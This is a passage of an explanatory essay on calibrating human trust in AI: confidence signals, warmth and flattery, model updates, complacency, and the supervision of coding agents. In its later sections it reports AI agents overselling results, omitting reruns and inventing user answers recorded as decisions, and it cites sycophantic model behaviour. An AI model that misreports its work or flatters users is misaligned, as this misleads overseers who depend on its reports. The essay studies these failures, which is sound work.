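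A developer could publish a dictionary of these phrases, but it would have to be specific to one model and might not hold for new kinds of question. People also differ, so an average of 70% for "likely" could include some who read it as 50% and others who read it as 90%. Stating a number avoids this problem, though the interviews show that people disagree about what the number refers to.

### Percentages, labels and shaded words

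In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 US adults who use AI, 79% thought it was important to know when a chatbot isn't confident about medical advice, and 59% thought so for everyday information. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways they checked an answer. They more often searched online or looked at the sources.

The same researchers then tested several kinds of signal on 5,151 people. Each person saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question about gardening, physics or medicine. The answer was right or wrong, and came with one of these:

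- no signal
- a label, or a more prominent bubble, showing high or low confidence
- a percentage (85% or 30%)
- icons showing the sources
- source icons with a sentence suggesting high or low confidence

The confidence signals made little difference to how accurate people thought the answers were. On a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), people rated answers with a high-confidence signal 3.77 and answers with a low-confidence signal 3.62. There was no sign that the difference was larger when the signals were percentages, although someone who took 85% and 30% as probabilities should have rated the two answers very differently. People also weren't good at telling right answers from wrong ones, rating them 3.78 and 3.63. The wrong answers included advice to water a snake plant every day and to start a blood pressure drug at five times the usual dose.

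After participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of signal no longer made a detectable difference to their trust in the chatbot. This is weak evidence against signals, because people need them before they know whether an answer is right. The small effect beforehand is more worrying, but each participant saw only one signal, and people might pay more attention to signals after seeing them on many answers.

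Trust fell by 1.42 points on a five-point scale when people learned that the answer was wrong, but rose by only 0.45 when they learned that it was right. This asymmetry can be rational. Suppose someone thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be 90% or 60% reliable, so she expects it to be right 75% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one right answer should raise that to 78%, and one wrong answer should lower it to 66%. The fall is three times as large as the rise because a wrong answer was less expected. It also makes sense that trust fell further when a wrong answer had come with high confidence. But a drop of 1.42 points seems large for one answer, unless people were rating the answer rather than the chatbot.

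More detailed signals don't necessarily make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw either a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on the words the model was least sure of.

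Shading made people agree with the model more often (73%, compared with 67% without any signal). The diagram didn't raise agreement, but people who saw it were less likely to check by clicking on links (32%, compared with 56%) or searching the web (25%, compared with 34%). They were also less confident in their own answers. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in every group, with no significant differences.

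Shading may be a poor guide to errors because it shows the probability the model assigned to each word, which can differ from its confidence in the facts. A model might split the probability between "doctor" and "physician" in a sentence that is certainly true. The scores in the other two groups came from asking the model how uncertain it was, so the experiment can't show whether the level of detail, the way of measuring uncertainty or the design of the display caused the differences. Villavicencio and colleagues accept this limitation because developers would normally use different methods at each level of detail.

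### Warmth, flattery and feeling understood

A model's manner can also affect trust without making its answers more reliable. The evidence is clearest for flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people had more confidence in the capability, reliability and morals of a model that affirmed their existing beliefs. Someone who is sure of her opinion may take a model's agreement as evidence that the model is right, but it isn't evidence if the model agrees with everyone.

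The results for warmth are less consistent. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six factual questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. A chatbot answered half of them wrongly. Some participants saw a warm version that gave the same answers but added emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed more with the warm version, even though the page had a web search button. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on attitudes they already had, such as their trust in chatbots. Some people always checked and others never did, so a warning on a particular answer might not change either group's behavior.

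The same researchers got a different result in a larger experiment, reported in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026). They had 407 people decide whether a fictional city should set aside money for the risks of a flood barrier, as experts recommended. An AI assistant then argued against the experts. Warmth on its own made the assistant less persuasive, and so did tailoring its explanations to people's jobs or hobbies. Combining the two made it more persuasive again, but no more so than the plain version. Neither warmth nor tailoring detectably changed people's decisions. In every group, most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant.

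Perhaps emojis seem friendly in a quiz but out of place in a discussion of flooding. The two experiments also measured different things, because the quiz had right answers, unlike the budget decision. The results don't show that warmth generally makes people rely on AI more, and the second experiment suggests that a plain, fluent argument can persuade people without it.

Warmth could still be a problem if it makes models less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training models to be warm raised their error rate by about 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions, and by 11 points when the user had stated a false belief. If warmth also raises trust, this training would lead users to trust a model more while making it less reliable. These models had special training, though, so the result doesn't mean every friendly chatbot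 is less accurate.

People may also check less when they feel that a model understands them. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), warmer models got higher ratings for understanding people's thoughts and feelings. A model that asks questions may create a similar impression. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people were given everyday decisions such as buying earbuds or renting a flat. The assistant asked half of them two questions about their preferences before recommending options. These people felt better understood, spent less time reviewing the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including some that broke a stated requirement.

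Some of this extra acceptance was reasonable, because recommendations based on people's answers fitted their preferences better. But people were also more likely to accept an error in a part of the decision that a question had covered. For example, the assistant might ask whether someone wants to install a smart lock herself, then follow her preference but miss her one-week deadline. The question shows that the assistant considered her installation preference, but not that it checked the deadline. General trust in the assistant was the same in both groups, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have detected the difference in behaviour.

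### Can signals about single answers teach people a model's limits?

A reader can take a hedge on one tax answer as a reason to be careful with that answer. To know how far to trust the model on other tax questions, she has to notice that it hedges more often on tax than on other subjects. She could in principle learn how far to trust it on a subject faster from hedges than from errors, because she can see a hedge without checking the answer. If a model hedges on half of its tax answers and a tenth of its history answers, then after 20 of each she will typically have seen ten hedges about tax and two about history. But if the model's failures are scattered among nearly identical questions, as in Kelly and colleagues' tests, accurate hedges will be scattered too, and she will have no pattern to learn.

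None of these experiments tested whether people learn such patterns. The closest evidence is what people believe they have learned. Kim and colleagues asked participants whether they understood what the AI's answers were based on and when they might be wrong. The average rating was about 4 out of 5 with or without hedges, even though the AI was wrong half the time. The hedges were random, so they couldn't have taught anyone where it failed. Villavicencio and colleagues also found that none of their signals changed people's overall trust in the model or how transparent they thought it was.

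Readers might also take the absence of a hedge as an assurance, though Kim and colleagues' experiment showed little sign of this. People agreed with 85% of the unhedged answers in the impersonal group and 80% in the first-person group, compared with 81% in the group that never saw hedges. But they had only eight questions, which may be too few for anyone to start relying on the hedges.

A better test would have two groups use the same model for several hundred questions, but show accurate hedges to only one group. The researchers would then remove the hedges and ask everyone to predict how often the model would be right on new questions, some from the same subjects and some from unfamiliar ones. If the group that had seen hedges made better predictions, they would have learned something about the model's limits from the hedges. The test should include a subject in which the model is often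 wrong without hedging, because people might learn to trust it too much there.

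## What happens to trust when the system changes or works unattended?

Developers keep changing their systems, so a user's understanding of where a system fails can suddenly become outdated. This can cause problems even when the change is an improvement.

Suppose the bookkeeper has learned that her program reads handwritten invoices badly, so she checks only those. An update then fixes most of the handwriting problems but introduces mistakes on invoices in foreign currencies. These are invented figures for 2,000 invoices.

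| Kind of invoice | Number | Errors, old version | Errors, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed, home currency | 1,800 | 18 | 18 |
| Printed, foreign currency | 100 | 1 | 20 |
| Handwritten | 100 | 50 | 5 |
| All | 2,000 | 69 | 43 |

The program's accuracy rises from 96.6% to 97.9%. But if she keeps checking only the handwritten invoices, and catches every error there, the errors that reach her accounts double from 19 to 38.

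### Updates that break what users have learned

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) calls an update compatible if it adds no new errors. It measures compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right.

The researchers tested the effect of updates with Marvin, the assembly-line adviser from their earlier game. People played 150 rounds, and halfway through, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Players' scores improved when the update added no new errors. But when it moved the errors to new kinds of object, players did worse than they would have with the old Marvin, because they had to learn the new pattern of errors.

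At the game's payoffs (4 cents for accepting good advice, minus 16 for accepting bad advice), a player who knew exactly where Marvin failed would average 3.2 cents per object. A compatible update would eventually raise that to 3.4 cents. If all the new Marvin's errors instead fell on objects she had learned to accept, she would average 0.2 cents until she noticed. Immediate feedback on every decision helped the players recover.

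Bansal and colleagues also trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set made the models better at ranking cases by risk, but compatibility was only between 40% and 76%. The lowest figure is a little suspicious, because a new model that gets 60% of the old one's right answers wrong can be more accurate overall only if the old one was right less than 62.5% of the time. The researchers report how well the models ranked cases, not how often they were right, so some of the models trained on more data may have made more mistakes than the ones they replaced.

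Developers can reduce the problem by adding a penalty during training for errors on cases the old model got right. In these experiments, a modest penalty made updates more compatible with little loss of performance, while a large one reduced performance more.

A high compatibility score isn't necessarily reassuring, though. If the old version also made all of the new invoice program's other errors, the new program keeps 1,912 of the old version's 1,931 right answers, a score of 99%. If a system is already right 99% of the time, losing one right answer in a hundred doubles its errors.

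Chatbot users may not know that the system has changed. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made it so flattering that OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. The company later said it hadn't proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure faults at Anthropic intermittently made Claude's answers worse. A user who got a few bad answers in those weeks could easily have blamed chance.

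### How quickly old impressions expire

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with 50% success. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) put it at around 50 minutes for the best models in March 2025, and found that it had been doubling about every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, most of them in software.

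At that pace the horizon grows tenfold in a year. Suppose a model with a horizon of h hours has a chance of h/(h + t) of completing a task that takes a person t hours. With a two-hour horizon, the model completes a four-hour task 33% of the time. A year later the horizon is about 20 hours, and the success rate on the same task is 83%. Someone who saw the model fail once and still expects a 33% chance of success now undertrusts it by 50 percentage points.

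The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their length. In a reanalysis of METR's earlier data, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under different assumptions, but a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

People who use AI tools for a living describe sudden changes as well as steady growth. *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (Willison, 2026) reports that coding agents went from often making mistakes to being reliable enough for daily use with two model releases in November 2025. A programmer who gave up on them that October would have had an outdated view of them within weeks. At the research group Epoch AI, a researcher once tried to hand his own job to AI, which failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong,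 Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the best models scored 65% on a wider set of the group's regular work. The scores aren't directly comparable because the two sets of tasks differ, but the earlier result no longer described what AI could do.

Assuming that every old failure has gone away would be just as wrong. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found in November that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. METR's update included tasks that call for judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

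Even on software, the horizon is an average over very different tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at an 80% success rate, time horizons projected from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured in its own work. Part of the gap probably arises because METR's tasks are tidy and self-contained, unlike office work. But most users do office work, so a headline about 27-hour tasks could easily lead them to overtrust a model.

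*Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, by Marusich, Files and colleagues, reviews evidence that trust lags behind changes in reliability and moves less and less as people gain experience. Adjusting less is sensible if a system stays the same, but it gives too much weight to the past if the system changes. If a model succeeded on 50 of a user's first 100 tasks, and on 18 of 20 since an update, its average over all 120 is 57%, although the current version is probably right about 90% of the time. Telling the user the date of the update would let her discount the first 100 tasks.

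### Rarer failures, less checking

As a system gets more reliable, people check it less, and this can cancel much of the benefit. Suppose a program fails on 100 tasks in 1,000 and its user checks 90% of its work, so ten failures get past her. The next version fails a tenth as often, on ten tasks in 1,000, but she now checks only 10% of its work, so nine failures still get past her.

Users can reasonably check a system less often when it makes fewer errors. If a check takes as much effort as before but finds a tenth as many errors, many checks are no longer worth doing. Checking less becomes a problem when the remaining failures are severe, or when users' attention falls faster than the failure rate.

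Psychologists call this complacency. In a 1993 study, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while automation monitored for system malfunctions. For some people the automation's reliability stayed constant, and for others it switched between high and low every ten minutes. People with the constant automation noticed only about a third of the malfunctions it missed, while the others noticed about four fifths. When people only had to monitor, they did well with either kind. Complacency therefore seems to depend on whether the automation's reliability is constant and whether people have other work to do, as well as on how reliable it is. Both conditions are present when a user leaves an agent running and works on something else.

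Anthropic has since published a much larger test with a coding agent, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code writes and runs software, and traditionally asked the user to approve each action. A research firm paid 1,053 testers to use it and, in each session, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

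These results are poor, but the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing of their own to lose. Those who had handled 50 requests before the dangerous one appeared may have been people who approve things quickly, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop. And Anthropic published the study to justify replacing these requests with an automated check.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of such requests. Nearly all the requests are harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. A plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command does, and plans come up much less often, so they may be a better place to ask for users' attention.

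### How people supervise agents

Anthropic studied this supervision in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Claude Code's longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45, according to CFA UK's repost of the findings. The typical stretch lasted about 45 seconds, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki, and hardly changed.

The same summary compares new and experienced users:

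| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Let Claude act without approving each step | About 20% of sessions | Over 40% of sessions |
| Interrupt Claude while it works | 5% of turns | About 9% of turns |

Experienced users give the agent more freedom and also interrupt it more. A user who approves each step can stop a bad one by refusing it, but has to interrupt once the agent runs without approval. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving every step to watching for problems.

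This may not be better calibration, because the study doesn't show whether people interrupted at the right moments or missed the worst mistakes. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it before they became experienced, which would make trust appear to grow with practice even if no one's trust changed.

Figures from Anthropic's staff have a similar gap. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) reports that Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If success rose from 30% to 60%, failures fell by 43%, roughly in line with the 39% fall in interventions. If it rose from 45% to 90%, failures fell by 82%, and people were intervening more than twice as often per failure as before. Without the actual rates, outsiders can't tell whether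 interventions fell in proportion to failures.

Agents can take on some supervision by asking for help. AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode* reports from the same research that Claude stopped to ask for clarification twice as often as people interrupted it. Asking helps only with problems the agent detects, a weakness it shares with any other confidence signal.

The February figures predate a change to Claude Code's default setting. Since August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in a mode where software reviews each action instead of the user. Users who keep that setting will see even less of the work.

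### When the report is all the user sees

An agent that runs for hours takes far more steps than anyone wants to read, so the user mostly judges its work by the report at the end. She may have nothing else in front of her, unlike a driver who stops watching the road but can still look up.

Epoch AI's experiment shows how misleading such reports can be. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the group asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method that would match one from a recent paper by human researchers, which neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. After adjustment for running time, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Fable's achieved none.

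The models' reports made their work look better than it was. Both models had rerun almost identical experiments, which made a good score by chance more likely. If a useless method scores 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, the best of ten runs will typically score about 53. The models acknowledged in their working notes that the reruns would inflate the results, but Fable's report mentioned the reruns only in passing and for some measures, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both reports also described the models' methods at length without making clear that the methods did little or came from existing work.

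According to Owen and Bye, the reports left things out but weren't directly untrue, so a reader who checked each sentence would have found little to object to. The researchers discovered the omissions by going through the work itself, and having to do that removes much of the reason for delegating it.

This was a single, unusually hard research task. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined ordinary use by having a language model judge thousands of real coding sessions. It found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions from a public collection and 0.1% of Transluce's own sessions. In one public session, a tool for asking the user questions was broken and returned 16 empty replies. The agent made up the answers and recorded them as the user's decisions.

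If 1.8% of sessions include a severe case, someone who runs ten sessions a week would see one about every five or six weeks. The difference between the two collections suggests that the rate depends heavily on who uses the agent and for what. Both figures leave out milder cases, such as one in which an agent listed a menu link as "verified working" although it couldn't log in to see the page.

Overstated reports also distort the user's later trust, because she experiences an agent largely through its reports. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80 of 100 tasks but also reports success on 10 of the 20 it fails. If she doesn't check its work, she will remember a 90% success rate and believe the agent fails half as often as it does. Keeping an accurate tally of its reports won't correct the error, however long she does it.

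### What users would need to be told

The most basic disclosure about a change to a system is that it happened and when. With a version number and a date, the user with 120 tasks could have worked out which of them to discount. They would also help with temporary faults if the developer later says which days were affected.

The bookkeeper also needs to know what got worse. If she were told only that accuracy had improved from 96.6% to 97.9%, she would have no reason to change her routine. She would have a reason if she were told that the program now misreads one foreign-currency invoice in five. If she checked those 100 invoices instead of the handwritten ones, she would do the same amount of checking, but 23 errors would get through rather than 38. If she checked both groups, 18 would get through.

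Developers can find such regressions by running both versions on the same cases and listing, for each kind of task, the cases that only the old version got right. But Bansal and colleagues warn that an update can change a model in too many places for anyone to relearn, and that it is often impossible to summarise the changes in terms people understand. With a language model, the list might include thousands of unrelated questions. A user who depends on the system for a few kinds of task could save some of her past cases and rerun them after each update, which would at least cover the work she cares about.

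Transluce's rules for its judge are a good starting point for what an agent's report should include. A caveat counts only if it names the specific gap, so "let me know if you hit any issues" doesn't excuse an agent for not running a test. A claim that tests passed needs a record of the tests. Epoch's results suggest that the report should also state how many times the agent tried, which result it chose to report and what it borrowed from earlier work.

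Software could fill in much of this from the log, without relying on the agent's account. If the bookkeeper leaves an agent to process 400 invoices overnight, "all invoices entered successfully" gives her nothing to act on. A more useful report would say that the agent entered 400 invoices, compared 380 of the totals with the original pages, and couldn't read the other 20, so that she could check those 20 first in the morning.
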